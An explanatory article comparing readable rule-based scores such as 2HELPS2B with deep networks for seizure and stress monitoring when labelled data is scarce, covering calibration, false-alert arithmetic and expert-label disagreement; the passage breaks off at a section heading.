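# Interpretable rule-based models and deep learning in health monitoring when labelled data is scarce

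## Health monitoring, scarce labels and the two kinds of model

Health monitoring means measuring a person's condition repeatedly or continuously, with software that raises an alert or estimates a risk. On a hospital ward, the measurements may be only the pulse, temperature and breathing rate that a nurse enters in a chart every few hours. Elsewhere they come from watches, patches and headbands. *Advances and Challenges in Wearable Sensors for Health Monitoring* (Brazaca, Moreno Lozano and colleagues, 2026) divides the physical sensors in such devices into three kinds. Inertial sensors track motion, optical sensors use light to measure heart rate and blood oxygen, and electrical sensors record the small voltages that the heart and muscles produce. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's activity in much the same way, producing an electroencephalogram (EEG).

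Software that turns health measurements into alerts uses two broad kinds of model. A rule-based model consists of conditions or points that a person can read in full. A deep network is a neural network with many layers, which learns its own features from data and has too many parameters for anyone to read. The choice between them depends partly on the available labels. A label is the verified answer attached to a recording or a patient, such as "seizure" or "no seizure", and models learn from it. Wearable devices produce large numbers of signals, but almost none have labels (*Learning Longitudinal Health Representations from EHR and Wearable Data*, 2026).

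### From sensor to alert

A headband that hospitals use to look for seizures, made by the US company Ceribell, shows the usual steps in health monitoring. Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Ceribell, describe the headband's software in *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*. Ten electrodes pick up the EEG. Machine-learning models mark the stretches that look like seizure, and every ten seconds the software recalculates the share of the last five minutes they fill. A second component detects possible status epilepticus, a state of prolonged seizure that needs urgent treatment. It raises an alert after ten minutes of continuous seizure activity, or when seizures take up at least 20% of any hour.

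Anyone with a clock could check that last step. The device uses machine learning earlier, to decide which stretches count as seizure, so a single device can contain both a readable rule and a learned model.

### Why labels are scarce

Most recordings do not contain the event of interest. Alsherbini and colleagues gathered 604 headband recordings from three hospital systems and had five to seven experts read each one. By majority vote, eight recordings showed status epilepticus and another 14 showed seizures that fell short of it. At that rate, collecting 1,000 examples of status epilepticus would take about 75,000 recordings.

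Someone also has to label the recordings. A sleep technician may need up to two hours to label one eight-hour night, according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Self-Supervised Learning for Label-Efficient Sleep Staging* (Estevan, Sierra-Torralba and colleagues, 2025). Wearable devices make labelling harder. A sleep headband lacks the eye-movement, muscle and breathing signals that technicians rely on, so volunteers often have to wear full laboratory equipment on the same night. Technicians then label the laboratory recording and copy the labels to the headband recording.

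Expert readers also disagree with one another. The five experts who read all 604 Ceribell recordings agreed on 70.5% of the overall verdicts. For status epilepticus, one reader caught 12.5% of the cases identified by the group's majority, and another caught all of them. When Alsherbini and colleagues grouped the experts in threes and decided each case by majority vote, the number of cases ranged from 4 to 18, depending on the trio. Written criteria help, but they don't eliminate disagreement. *Sensitivity and specificity of the Salzburg EEG criteria for nonconvulsive status epilepticus* tested one such set in 2024, and two raters scored 107 of 469 EEGs differently. A model trained on labels like these also learns the habits of the people who supplied them.

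The last difficulty is that patients differ. Skull thickness, anatomy and resting rhythms shape an EEG, and seizures vary in location, frequency and strength from person to person. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding*, cite an experiment in which a network identified which of 40 people an EEG came from with 62.6% accuracy, compared with 2.5% by chance. So if recordings from the same person appear in both the training data and the test data, a network can score well by recognising the person. Li and colleagues report that accuracy above 95% in such tests can drop to about 60% on people absent from the training data.

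Simpler models also do worse on people who are not in their training data. Shahriar (2025), in *Why Nonlinear Models Matter*, used conventional machine learning on three sets of wristband data covering stress, exercise and mental effort. Accuracy was 0.89 to 0.98 in ordinary tests, but averaged 0.71, 0.63 and 0.50 when the models were tested on people not in the training data. For many purposes, more labelled data from the same few people does not make up for the small number of people.

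### Four rule-based models for one small problem

Suppose a patch measures heart rate, breathing rate and temperature in people recovering at home from an operation, and software must decide when to alert a nurse. Wearer A has a heart rate of 115 beats a minute, a breathing rate of 22 breaths a minute and a temperature of 38.4 °C. Wearer B's readings are 105, 23 and 37.2 °C. The cut-offs below are invented for illustration.

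| Form | The whole model | Wearer A | Wearer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Alert if heart rate is above 120. | No alert | No alert |
| If-then list | If breathing rate is above 24, alert. Otherwise, if heart rate is above 110 and temperature is above 38 °C, alert. Otherwise, no alert. | Alert | No alert |
| Decision tree | Is heart rate above 110? If yes, alert only if temperature is above 38 °C. If no, alert only if breathing rate is above 24. | Alert | No alert |
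| Point score | Breathing rate above 20: 2 points. Heart rate above 100: 1 point. Temperature above 38 °C: 1 point. Alert at 3 points or more. | Alert (4 points) | Alert (3 points) |

Order matters in the if-then list because the first rule that fires determines the outcome. The tree could also be written as a list, with one rule for each path from the top question to an answer. Unlike the others, the point score adds findings together, so wearer B triggers an alert with two moderate findings and no severe one. Hanselle, Heid and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning*, note that medicine has long used such scores. One well-known example is APACHE III, which estimates the risk of death in intensive care.

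Experts can write any of these four models from medical knowledge. An algorithm can also learn any of them from labelled data, and Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, survey how. For point scores, one method searches for the set of points that minimises the following sum (leaving out a small tie-breaking term):

$$\frac{E}{n} + \lambda k$$

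Here *n* is the number of labelled patients, *E* is the number whom the score puts on the wrong side of the cut-off, and *k* is the number of findings that carry points. The constant λ sets the penalty for each additional finding. The method allows only whole-number points from a fixed range, so that a person can add up the score by hand. For decision trees, the standard algorithms pick the best question for the top, then the best for each branch, and never revise those choices. Newer algorithms search over whole trees, and several studies that Vidal and Ferry cite found the resulting trees a few percentage points more accurate on new data.

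A finished rule-based model does not always show whether experts wrote its rules or an algorithm learned them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a three-rule list for predicting re-arrest that looks like a rule of thumb, though an algorithm extracted it from data. The origin matters a great deal when labels are scarce, because expert-written rules need labels only for checking, while learned rules also need them for training.

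A rule-based form also doesn't guarantee that people will understand the model. Vidal and Ferry add the condition that the model must have few parameters; a tree with a thousand branches is readable only in principle. But brevity may be an unreliable guide to understanding. Fürnkranz's *Towards Interpretable Rule Learning* summarises a crowdsourcing study in which rule length made no difference to how plausible people found the rules in two subject areas, while people preferred longer rules in two others.

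### How a deep network learns from raw signals

All four models in the table start from quantities that somebody has already chosen, such as heart rate, which engineers call hand-crafted features. A deep network can instead start from the raw signal. Its first layer multiplies short stretches of the signal by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes each sum through a simple function. Each later layer does the same to the outputs of the layer before it, so later layers can respond to longer and more complicated patterns. The weights start as random numbers. Training compares the network's outputs with the labels, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times.

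The sleep network that Estevan and colleagues trained takes two channels of headband EEG in 30-second slices. At 128 measurements a second per channel, each slice holds 7,680 numbers. The first part of the network condenses these to 64 numbers, and nobody chose what those represent. The second part takes 100 slices in order, or 50 minutes of the night, and assigns a sleep stage to each slice.

This freedom means the network needs more labelled data. An expert who writes a rule about fever already knows that fever matters, but the network has to learn from labelled examples alone which patterns in 7,680 numbers go with which answer. When examples are few, many accidental patterns fit them as well as the real ones do. Learning these accidental patterns is called overfitting, and a 2026 review, *Wearable Sensing Systems for Multi-Modal Body Fluid Monitoring*, lists it as a tendency of deep networks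 wherever samples are small or noisy.

Estevan and colleagues measured how a sleep-staging network's accuracy depends on the amount of labelled data. They had 128 labelled nights, set half aside for testing and trained the network on growing shares of the other half. With 2.5% of that half, a night or two, it assigned the right stage 63% of the time. Accuracy rose to 74% with 10%, about six nights, and to 85% with all 64 nights. Sleep is an easy case, since every night supplies hundreds of labelled slices, whereas most recordings made to detect seizures contain none. Pretraining, which means first training the network on plentiful data without the labels of interest, can reduce the need for labels. It raised accuracy with 2.5% of the training nights from 63% to 70%.

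### Black boxes and explanations

A black box is a model whose users cannot see how it reaches its output. Rudin separates two causes: the model may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or its owner may keep it secret. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) makes the same distinction and adds a third obstacle, the technical illiteracy of the people affected. These causes need different remedies. Publishing every weight of a deep network would not make it easier to follow. Even the simple point score in the table would become a black box if its owner kept the points secret.

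Explanations divide in a similar way. An inherently interpretable model is its own explanation. Wearer B's alert, for example, came entirely from two points for breathing and one for heart rate. A post hoc explanation uses a separate method after training to account for a black box's output. SHAP, a popular method, gives each input a share of the credit for a particular prediction. In *Exploring the Applications of Explainability in Wearable Data Analytics*, Abdelaal, Aupetit and colleagues (2024) reviewed 25 studies and found that post hoc methods were the more common choice, with SHAP prominent among them. Post hoc explanations are always approximations, because one that matched the black box in every case could replace it. This is one of Rudin's reasons for arguing that high-stakes decisions should not rest on them.

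### Counting false alerts

Suppose that 1,000 people wear a monitor and five of them have a real event. The model's sensitivity, the share of real events that it catches, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of non-events that it correctly leaves alone, is 95%. Both figures sound good. On average the model catches 4.5 of the five events, but it also raises an alert for 5% of the 995 people who had none, or about 50 false alerts. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are real events, is therefore

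$$\frac{4.5}{4.5 + 49.75} \approx 8\%$$

A nurse who answers every alert will find nothing wrong about eleven times out of twelve, so only about 8% of alerts are correct. Perfect sensitivity would raise that share to just 9%, while a specificity of 99% would raise it to 31%.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a model gets right, hides the problem. This model classifies roughly 950 of the 1,000 wearers correctly, or 95%. Software that never raised an alert would classify 995 correctly but miss every event. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) warn in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the rarer the event, the easier it is to beat a model's accuracy by calling everybody low-risk.

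Their own example shows how much positive predictive value depends on the base rate. The ADNEX model estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and nearly half of the 894 women in their data had a malignant one. At the recommended cut-off, ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer, so its positive predictive value was 72% even though its specificity was only 64%. The Ceribell software had a much higher specificity, 93.9%, and detected seven of the eight cases of status epilepticus. But because those cases were so rare, only about one in six of the recordings it flagged showed the condition.

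Sensitivity and specificity change with the cut-off, but the AUC does not. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random case with the event above a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. Dividing every predicted risk by 100, for example, would leave the AUC unchanged but make the predictions useless to a surgeon. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, yet there were 23% more cancers than it predicted.

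### Four claims for rules

People who favour rules in health monitoring tend to make four claims. One is that rules need fewer labels, which is almost certainly true when experts write the rules but much less certain when an algorithm has to learn them. Another is that rules supply explanations people can use. For this to be true, reading the rules must help a clinician or patient make better decisions or catch more of the model's mistakes, so legibility alone is not enough.

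People also often claim, with more confidence than the evidence supports, that clinicians and patients distrust black boxes and would trust readable models more. Abdelaal and colleagues say the wearable studies they reviewed were weak in evaluating explanations with actual users.

The final claim is that rules give up little accuracy or safety. Rudin defends it for structured data with meaningful features, where simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Vidal and Ferry, who are sympathetic to interpretable models, concede that single decision trees rarely compete on complex prediction tasks. A chart of vital signs is the kind of data Rudin describes, but raw signals from a wrist or scalp are not, at least until someone works out which features to extract.

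## A seizure-risk score that doctors add up by hand

Many seizures in seriously ill patients cause no convulsions, and only an EEG reveals them. Hospitals therefore leave electrodes on some patients for a day or longer, which ties up equipment, technicians and the specialists who read the recordings. 2HELPS2B is a point score that helps doctors decide how long to keep monitoring. It adds points for six findings, five from the EEG and one from the patient's history, and converts the total into a probability of seizure. Struck, Ustun and colleagues introduced it in 2017 in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*. An algorithm picked the findings and their points from several thousand recordings, although a committee of neurologists could plausibly have written the score.

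### Six findings and a probability

The definitions below follow *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020), a later test of the score.

| Finding | What the reader looks for | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges | Short bursts of fast rhythmic activity, under ten seconds long | 2 |
| Lateralised or independent patterns | Sharp waves recurring at regular intervals, or rhythmic slow waves, on one side of the brain; or separate sets of recurring sharp waves on both sides | 1 |
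| Prior seizure | Past epilepsy, or a recent event that looked like a seizure | 1 |
| Sporadic epileptiform discharges | Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| Frequency above 2 Hz | A recurring pattern that repeats more than twice a second (generalised slow waves do not count) | 1 |
| "Plus" features | Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern from the second row | 1 |

The name is a mnemonic: 2 Hz, Epileptiform discharges, Lateralised patterns, Plus features, prior Seizure, and 2 points for Brief discharges. For a total of *s* points, the risk is

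$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,3-s}}$$

Totals from 0 to 5 give seizure risks of 4.7%, 11.9%, 26.9%, 50%, 73.1% and 88.1%, which match the published figures when rounded to whole percentages. Totals of 6 and 7 give more than 95%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of a seizure by *e*, or about 2.7.

For example, a patient with a brain haemorrhage has had a seizure before (1 point). The EEG shows sharp waves, called lateralised periodic discharges, over the left side of the brain (1 point), and they recur 2.5 times a second (1 point). The total is 3, so the exponent is zero and the estimated risk is 50%. Among patients with that total, 52% had a seizure in the 2017 data and 55% in the 2020 data. A doctor who doubts the report of the earlier seizure can subtract that point, which lowers the estimated risk to 27%.

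### How RiskSLIM chose the points

The algorithm behind the score is RiskSLIM, which Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, describe in full. Its second author is the same Rudin who argues against explaining black boxes after the fact. RiskSLIM resembles the point-score method in the previous section, but that method's count of errors does not produce probabilities. RiskSLIM replaces the count with a quantity called the logistic loss and minimises

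$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i z_i}\right) + C_0 k$$

Here *z* is a patient's points plus a fitted constant, which is −3 for 2HELPS2B. *y* is 1 if the patient had a seizure and −1 if not, *k* is the number of findings that carry points, and *C*₀ sets the penalty for each finding. A patient who has a seizure after the model gave a risk of 5% adds 3.05 to the sum inside the average. The same seizure adds 0.69 if the model gave 50%, and 0.13 if it gave 88%. Confident mistakes therefore add the most to the loss, and a model keeps the loss low by matching its probabilities to the rates at which seizures occur.

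Struck, Ustun and colleagues chose the findings for 2HELPS2B from 24 candidates. They allowed at most six, each with a whole-number weight from −10 to 10. That leaves roughly nine trillion ways to give points to six findings, even before choosing the constant, far too many to try one by one.

RiskSLIM avoids trying every possible score by ruling out whole regions of weights at once. The loss plotted against the weights forms a bowl-shaped surface, and a flat plane that touches the bowl at one point lies below it everywhere else. Several such planes give a lower limit on the loss for every score in a region. If that limit is higher than the loss of the best score found so far, the algorithm discards the region. Otherwise it splits the region and continues. When no regions remain, it has proved that no permitted score fits the training data better than the best one it found. The proof does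 not extend to future patients, though a model with so few adjustable parts has little room to overfit.

The usual shortcut is to fit an ordinary logistic regression, whose weights are fractions, and then round the weights. Struck, Ustun and colleagues tried this under the same limits. The rounded model ranked patients as well as RiskSLIM did, with an AUC of 0.821 against 0.819, but its probabilities were much less accurate. The typical gap between predicted and observed risk was 8.9 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for RiskSLIM. This is a serious defect in a score meant to give doctors a probability such as 5% or 50%, and AUC does not measure it.

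### What simplicity cost in 2017 and 2019

The 2017 study used 5,427 recordings from 4,772 patients at three US hospitals. Each recording lasted more than six hours, and about one in eight contained a seizure. The researchers split the data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing once. The AUC of 0.819 and the calibration error of 2.7% are averages over the five tests.

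They also fitted a model with no limit on its size and no rounding, which used 21 variables and reached an AUC of 0.837, with a calibration error of 2.0%. The difference is small enough to accept for a score that a doctor can work out at the bedside. However, there is little evidence for the highest scores, since only ten recordings scored 6 and none scored 7.

Two years later, the group compared the score with a neural network in *Comparison of machine learning models for seizure prediction in hospitalized patients* (Struck, Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2019). They had 7,716 recordings, many of them from the first study. They trained three models on 60% of the recordings and tested them on the other 3,087. RiskSLIM, now choosing from about 40 candidate variables, selected the same six findings and gave them the same points. Because the data overlapped, this is weaker evidence than a replication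 on new data, but it suggests that the choice of findings was not a fluke of one sample.

| Model | AUC | Calibration error | Patients called low-risk | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.85 | 2.8% | 38% | 97% |
| Elastic net | 0.84 | 2.1% | 31% | 97% |
| 2HELPS2B | 0.83 | 2.3% | 43% | 97% |

An elastic net is a logistic regression that shrinks its weights to limit overfitting. "Low-risk" here means a predicted risk below 5%. The negative predictive value is the share of low-risk patients who had no seizure. Among all the test patients, 84.5% had none, so a value of 97% means the low-risk group had seizures less often than the test patients overall.

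Struck and colleagues recommended the score partly because it cleared the most patients as low-risk. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a total of 0 corresponds to a risk of 4.7%, which happens to fall just under the 5% cut-off, so every patient with that total counts as low-risk. The network produces a continuous range of risks, so a slightly higher cut-off would have cleared more patients, perhaps without missing more seizures. The network also had a small but statistically significant lead in AUC.

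Both studies are now dated as tests of neural networks. The 2019 network had five layers, and its inputs were the same kind of yes-or-no findings that the score uses. Trained people had already extracted these findings from the EEGs, and the network never received the recordings themselves. Inputs like these leave little more for a network to learn. Struck and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in 2019. They thought that further gains would have to come from new kinds of input, possibly including automated analysis of the EEG, because other learning methods would add little.

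### From a probability to hours of monitoring

The 2020 study showed how hospitals could use the predicted probability of a seizure to decide when to take the electrodes off. It used data from 2,111 new patients at six centres, five in the United States and one in Brussels. Over the whole recording, the score had an AUC of 0.804 and a calibration error of 4.0%, slightly worse than in 2017, though the difference was not statistically clear. The researchers then recalculated the score from the first hour of EEG alone, leaving out patients who had a seizure in that hour.

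About 40% of these patients scored 0, and 3.1% of them had a seizure in the next 72 hours. Another 40% scored 1, with a risk of 12%, and the rest scored 2 or more, with a risk of 27%. To bring the chance of missing a seizure below 5%, Struck and colleagues recommend stopping after the first hour for a score of 0, after 12 hours for a score of 1, and after at least 24 hours for anything higher. The patient with the brain haemorrhage would fall in the last group.

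The 5% limit is a choice, and the study also gives monitoring times for a stricter one. A hospital willing to miss only 2% would have to monitor patients with a score of 0 for 3.3 hours and those with a score of 1 for 29 hours. Most of the extra monitoring would fall on the middle group, whose monitoring time would more than double.

The validation had weaknesses. Researchers took the findings from medical records and EEG reports, and treated anything a report did not mention as absent. Almost half the patients came from one Boston hospital. The people who built the score also led its validation.

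Hospitals have since begun to use the score. The University of North Carolina's neurology department announced a 2025 study of it as a guide to monitoring time. In VJNeurology's *The 2HELPS2B score* (2025), the neurologist Clio Rubinos, who supervised that study, reports fewer hours of monitoring in low-risk patients with no loss in seizure detection. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* describes a Texas hospital system that includes the score in its EEG reports. Most of the doctors in its two community hospitals are not epilepsy specialists, and the score gave them clearer guidance on when to stop monitoring. The readable model helped partly because specialists and non-specialists could discuss the same number.

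Using the score for other purposes has less support. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness*, a small retrospective study at several hospitals, found that the score was related to recovery and death, but warns against using it to guide decisions about either.

### A test on short recordings in Taipei

Many hospitals have no continuous EEG. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, applied the score to 670 routine recordings, most 20 to 30 minutes long, from one such hospital in the Taipei area. Of the recordings from patients with clinical seizures, 90% scored at least 1, compared with 13% of the others.

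Much of that contrast is circular. Patients earned the point for a prior seizure in 295 recordings, and all 295 counted as clinical seizures in the results. None of the 333 recordings in the seizure-free group had the point, though one would expect at least a few intensive care patients with old, inactive epilepsy to have no seizure during their stay. The history item and the outcome evidently drew on some of the same events, so the score partly contained what it was supposed to predict. The overlap was incomplete, since 42 of the 337 recordings with clinical seizures lacked the point.

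Hsiao and colleagues also report a cleaner outcome, seizures in the 24 hours after the EEG. This analysis excludes 26 recordings that already showed a seizure.

| Score | Recordings | Seizure within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 297 | 0 (0%) |
| 1 | 218 | 26 (12%) |
| 2 | 100 | 37 (37%) |
| 3 | 24 | 18 (75%) |
| 4 or more | 5 | 5 (100%) |

The score's AUC was 0.881. Of the 295 recordings with the history point, 79 preceded a seizure, compared with 7 of the 349 without it. Those counts imply that the history item alone would have an AUC of about 0.77. The EEG findings therefore improved the predictions, but most of the score's predictive power came from a single question about the patient's past.

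The zero in the first row may also be an undercount, because without continuous EEG the hospital mostly caught seizures with visible convulsions. Patients in any row could have had the silent seizures that 2HELPS2B was built to anticipate without anyone noticing.

### Who does the reading

Adding up the points takes seconds, but someone must first identify the EEG features that earn them. This requires knowing the standard terms of the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society, which define what counts as a periodic discharge or a "plus" feature. Everyone who entered patients in the 2017 database had to complete a training module and pass an examination. In Taipei, an epilepsy specialist re-read every recording before the researchers calculated a score.

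2HELPS2B moves the expert work from training to use, because the score needs an expert for every patient for as long as a hospital uses it. A network that works from the raw EEG needs a great deal of expert labelling before anyone can use it, but very little for each new patient. The 2019 comparison could not show this difference because its network depended on the same human coding as the score.

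Training the score also required labels. An expert had labelled each of the 5,427 recordings for about two dozen findings and for whether a seizure had occurred. Doctors did much of this labelling during ordinary care, which saved the researchers work, but a hospital with only 50 labelled recordings could not have developed a score this way with any confidence.

Reading errors carry over into the total score. If a tired reader overlooks the recurring sharp waves in the patient described earlier, the score loses one point for the lateralised pattern and another for its frequency. It falls from 3 to 1, which lowers the estimated risk from 50% to 12% and the recommended monitoring from at least 24 hours to 12. A doctor could still check every step of the arithmetic, but that would not reveal the mistake.

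Such disagreements are common. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used labels from 124 raters, who sorted short stretches of EEG into six classes: seizure, four recurring patterns, and "other". Two raters agreed on average only 52% of the time. Struck and colleagues cite earlier work that found high agreement among readers who use the standard terms, so agreement in ordinary practice may be higher or lower than 52%, depending on the readers and how ambiguous the recordings are.

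### Networks that start from the EEG itself

A recent network for the same six classes gives an idea of how many labels it takes to replace the person who reads the EEG. In *An Automated Classifier of Harmful Brain Activities for Clinical Usage*, Sun, Si and colleagues (2025) trained it on 106,800 labelled EEG segments from 1,950 patients. That is about twenty times as many labelled items as 2HELPS2B had, from fewer than half as many people. Between one and 28 experts labelled each segment, and nearly 40,000 had labels from at least ten.

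Even so, Sun and colleagues started with a network that was partly pretrained on plentiful data from an unrelated field. Its first layer converts 50 seconds of EEG from 16 channels into something like a colour picture. The next part is an image-recognition network that had already learned from a large collection of labelled photographs. The full network then gives a probability for each of the six classes in the middle ten seconds.

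The network's AUC for telling one class from the rest ranged from 0.93 to 0.97. Its performance varied more between classes when it had to choose a single one. On the segments with the most expert opinions, it found 80% of the lateralised periodic discharges, while individual experts found 71% of those identified by the majority. For seizures, the figures were 58% and 61%. But it found only 37% of the lateralised rhythmic slow waves, compared with 54% for the experts. That pattern is worth a point in 2HELPS2B, so a hospital that used this network to read EEGs would score some patients too low.

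The network's AUCs are not comparable with the score's 0.83, because the network recognises patterns already visible in ten seconds of EEG, while the score estimates whether a seizure will occur during hours or days of monitoring. 2HELPS2B relies on people to recognise the EEG features it uses, and the network's six classes do not cover all of them, since they leave out brief rhythmic discharges and "plus" features.

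Researchers can also get labels for seizure forecasting by following patients and recording when they have seizures, so experts don't have to code the EEG patterns. *Deep Learning for the Prediction of Time-to-Seizure in Epilepsy using Routine EEG*, a 2025 conference abstract, describes a network trained this way on only 504 recordings from 451 people with epilepsy. It predicted how soon the next seizure would come over an 18-month period. Its concordance index, a measure like the AUC but for the timing of events, was 0.67, against 0.63 for a model that used only clinical information. The test included only 83 patients, so the 0.04 gap is weak evidence that the network is better. The patients were also not in intensive care, so the result is of little use in judging whether a network could replace 2HELPS2B.

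### A network that shows similar cases

Barnett and colleagues, based mainly at Duke University and Harvard, used a neural network but tried to give readers a way to check its output. Rudin and the neurologist Brandon Westover, who both worked on 2HELPS2B, led the project. The team trained and tested the network, ProtoPMed-EEG, on 50,697 labelled samples from 2,711 patients. It condenses a new sample to 1,275 numbers and measures how close they are to those of a set of prototypes, which are real EEG samples from earlier patients. A final layer turns the similarities into a score for each class. As an explanation, the user sees the closest prototypes and how much each one contributed.

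Some prototypes belong to two classes because many recordings fall between two patterns, such as a seizure and a periodic discharge. A sample needed votes from at least 20 experts to become a prototype.

Making ProtoPMed-EEG interpretable did not reduce its accuracy. Its AUC was 0.87 for seizures and between 0.92 and 0.96 for the four recurring patterns, higher in each case than that of SPaRCNet, a black box built for the same task. But ProtoPMed-EEG's training started from SPaRCNet's weights, which had already been trained on labelled data. The comparison therefore does not show that an interpretable network could reach this accuracy without those weights, or with fewer labelled examples. On 1,500 samples from another Boston hospital, the average AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.85.

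The study also tested the network with users. Eight people completed the test, including a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties, none of them an EEG expert. Each classified the same 100 samples twice, two weeks apart, once with the network's help and once without, with the order of the two rounds chosen at random. Average accuracy rose from 47% without help to 71% with it, and all eight improved. They also took longer over each sample with help, 32 seconds instead of 25, which suggests that they were doing more than copying an answer.

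The experiment cannot show whether the explanations caused the gain. Users saw a matching prototype next to a bar chart of the network's predictions, but nobody saw the bar chart alone or had help from a black box. A black-box network of the same accuracy might have produced the same gain. Experts also largely agreed on the samples used, so the task was probably easier for both the network and its users than it would be on a ward.

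Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation has a limit as well. A user can see that the network treats two EEGs as similar, but not whether this is because of the height of the waves or their spacing. The computation that produces the 1,275 numbers is as unreadable as in any other deep network. By contrast, the sum in 2HELPS2B is fully readable, but it depends on a specialist's judgements, which a user can't inspect.

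The two approaches could be combined. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2025) applies the comparison with earlier cases to the isolated discharges that occur between seizures, which are worth one point in 2HELPS2B. If networks of this kind became reliable for all five EEG findings, software could propose the points and a doctor could check each one against examples before adding them up. The doctor would still need to know enough about EEGs to recognise a bad match.

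## Stress detection from a wristband: expert rules against a neural network

A specialist has to find the features in an EEG before anyone can add up the 2HELPS2B points. Nobody reads a wristband's signals as they arrive, so the rules have to detect the features automatically. Researchers at the University of Salzburg wrote such rules to detect moments of acute stress, and *An Explainable Deep Learning Approach for Stress Detection in Wearable Sensor Measurements* (Moser, Ehrhart and Resch, 2024) compares them with a neural network. The group mainly wanted to help city planners find places that frighten cyclists and pedestrians, but, as is usual in health monitoring, it had plenty of signal and few labels.

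Twenty-eight volunteers sat in groups of three to five, each wearing an Empatica E4 wristband. After a rest period, the experimenters sounded an air horn ten times at irregular intervals of about one to two minutes. Each blast served as a label, so the project produced 280 labelled events without an expert having to read any recordings. No session lasted more than 22 minutes.

These labels record exactly when the horn sounded, but not whether it stressed anybody. *Detecting Moments of Stress from Measurements of Wearable Physiological Sensors* (Kyriakou, Resch and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier experiment with much the same protocol, in which 19 volunteers were asked to rate each blast. On average they felt stress at 8.5 of the ten blasts, and the last few bothered them least.

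### How skin reacts to a loud noise

Stress activates the sweat glands, and sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better. According to the research that Kyriakou and colleagues summarise, conductance starts to rise one to five seconds after a startling event. It climbs for another one to five seconds, then takes one to ten seconds to fall halfway back. This rise and fall, called the skin-conductance response, occurs on top of a slowly drifting base level, which the researchers filter out.

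Skin also produces such bumps without any stimulus, and EDA Guidelines' *Peak Detection Approaches* puts the number at one to three a minute. Even a detector that recognised bumps perfectly would therefore raise many false alerts.

### Five rules and a score out of 100

Kyriakou and colleagues based five rules on the shape of the stress response described in the literature. Each second of the recording gets a full, half or zero score for each rule.

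| Rule | Full marks | Half marks |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance increase | Rises for 2 to 5 seconds in a row | Rises for more than 5 and up to 8 seconds |
| Temperature decrease | Skin starts to cool 3 seconds after conductance starts to rise, and cools for at least 3 seconds | Cooling starts somewhat earlier or later |
| Rising time | 1 to 5 seconds from start to peak | More than 5 and up to 15 seconds |
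| Slope | At least 10 degrees | At least 8 degrees |
| Spacing | More than 10 seconds since the last detected moment of stress | None |

The researchers set each rule's weight by comparing the rules in pairs, and the weights add up to 100. A total of 75 or more counts as a moment of stress. According to a later Salzburg field study, *Assessing the association between overcrowding and human physiological stress response*, the first four rules are worth 80 points together, which leaves 20 for spacing. The first and third rules measure almost the same thing, so a short, quick rise scores points under both.

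These expert rules also depended on labels. Kyriakou and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the cut-offs until the rules caught as many of the horn blasts as possible. With 19 volunteers and ten blasts each, that took 190 labelled events, while the neural network in the 2024 comparison was trained on 180. So the usual argument that experts can write rules without training data doesn't really apply here.

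Kyriakou and colleagues warn that their cut-offs are not universal, and a new wristband could be enough to make them unreliable. *Validity Assessment of Wrist-Worn Electrodermal Activity Measurement* reports an average skin conductance of 0.61 microsiemens for the E4's successor, against 1.4 to 2.2 in earlier work with the E4. A fixed slope cut-off of 10 degrees would presumably be harder to reach on the newer device.

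The Salzburg group revised the rules in *An Individual-oriented Algorithm for Stress Detection in Wearable Sensor Measurements* (2023), and the neural network was compared with this revised version. Dehove, Mikuni and colleagues (2024) describe the revised algorithm in *Exploring the influence of urban art interventions on attraction and wellbeing*. It first measures a person's skin conductance at rest, then looks for departures from that baseline. Each rule that is met adds to a score with a maximum of 2.0, and the user chooses the alert threshold. The group also concluded from the revision that skin temperature reacts too slowly to reveal acute stress within ten seconds.

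### A network with a short memory

The network is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a design for data that arrive in sequence. It receives 16 seconds of conductance and skin temperature, one value of each per second, and returns a probability of stress. At each second *t* it updates a set of stored numbers, *c*, called the memory cell:

$$c_t = f_t \, c_{t-1} + i_t \, z_t$$

Here *z* is new information computed from the current readings and the network's previous output. The "gates" *f* and *i* lie between 0 and 1. If *f* is close to 1, the cell keeps its old contents, and if *i* is close to 0, it adds little of *z*. Training sets the weights that control the gates, so the network can learn, for example, to store the start of a rise until the recovery.

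The network therefore learned its own features, but from data the researchers had prepared using much of the knowledge in the rules. They chose the two signals, filtered out the slow drift, put each signal on a common scale and picked the 16-second window because it fits a typical response.

### Making up training data

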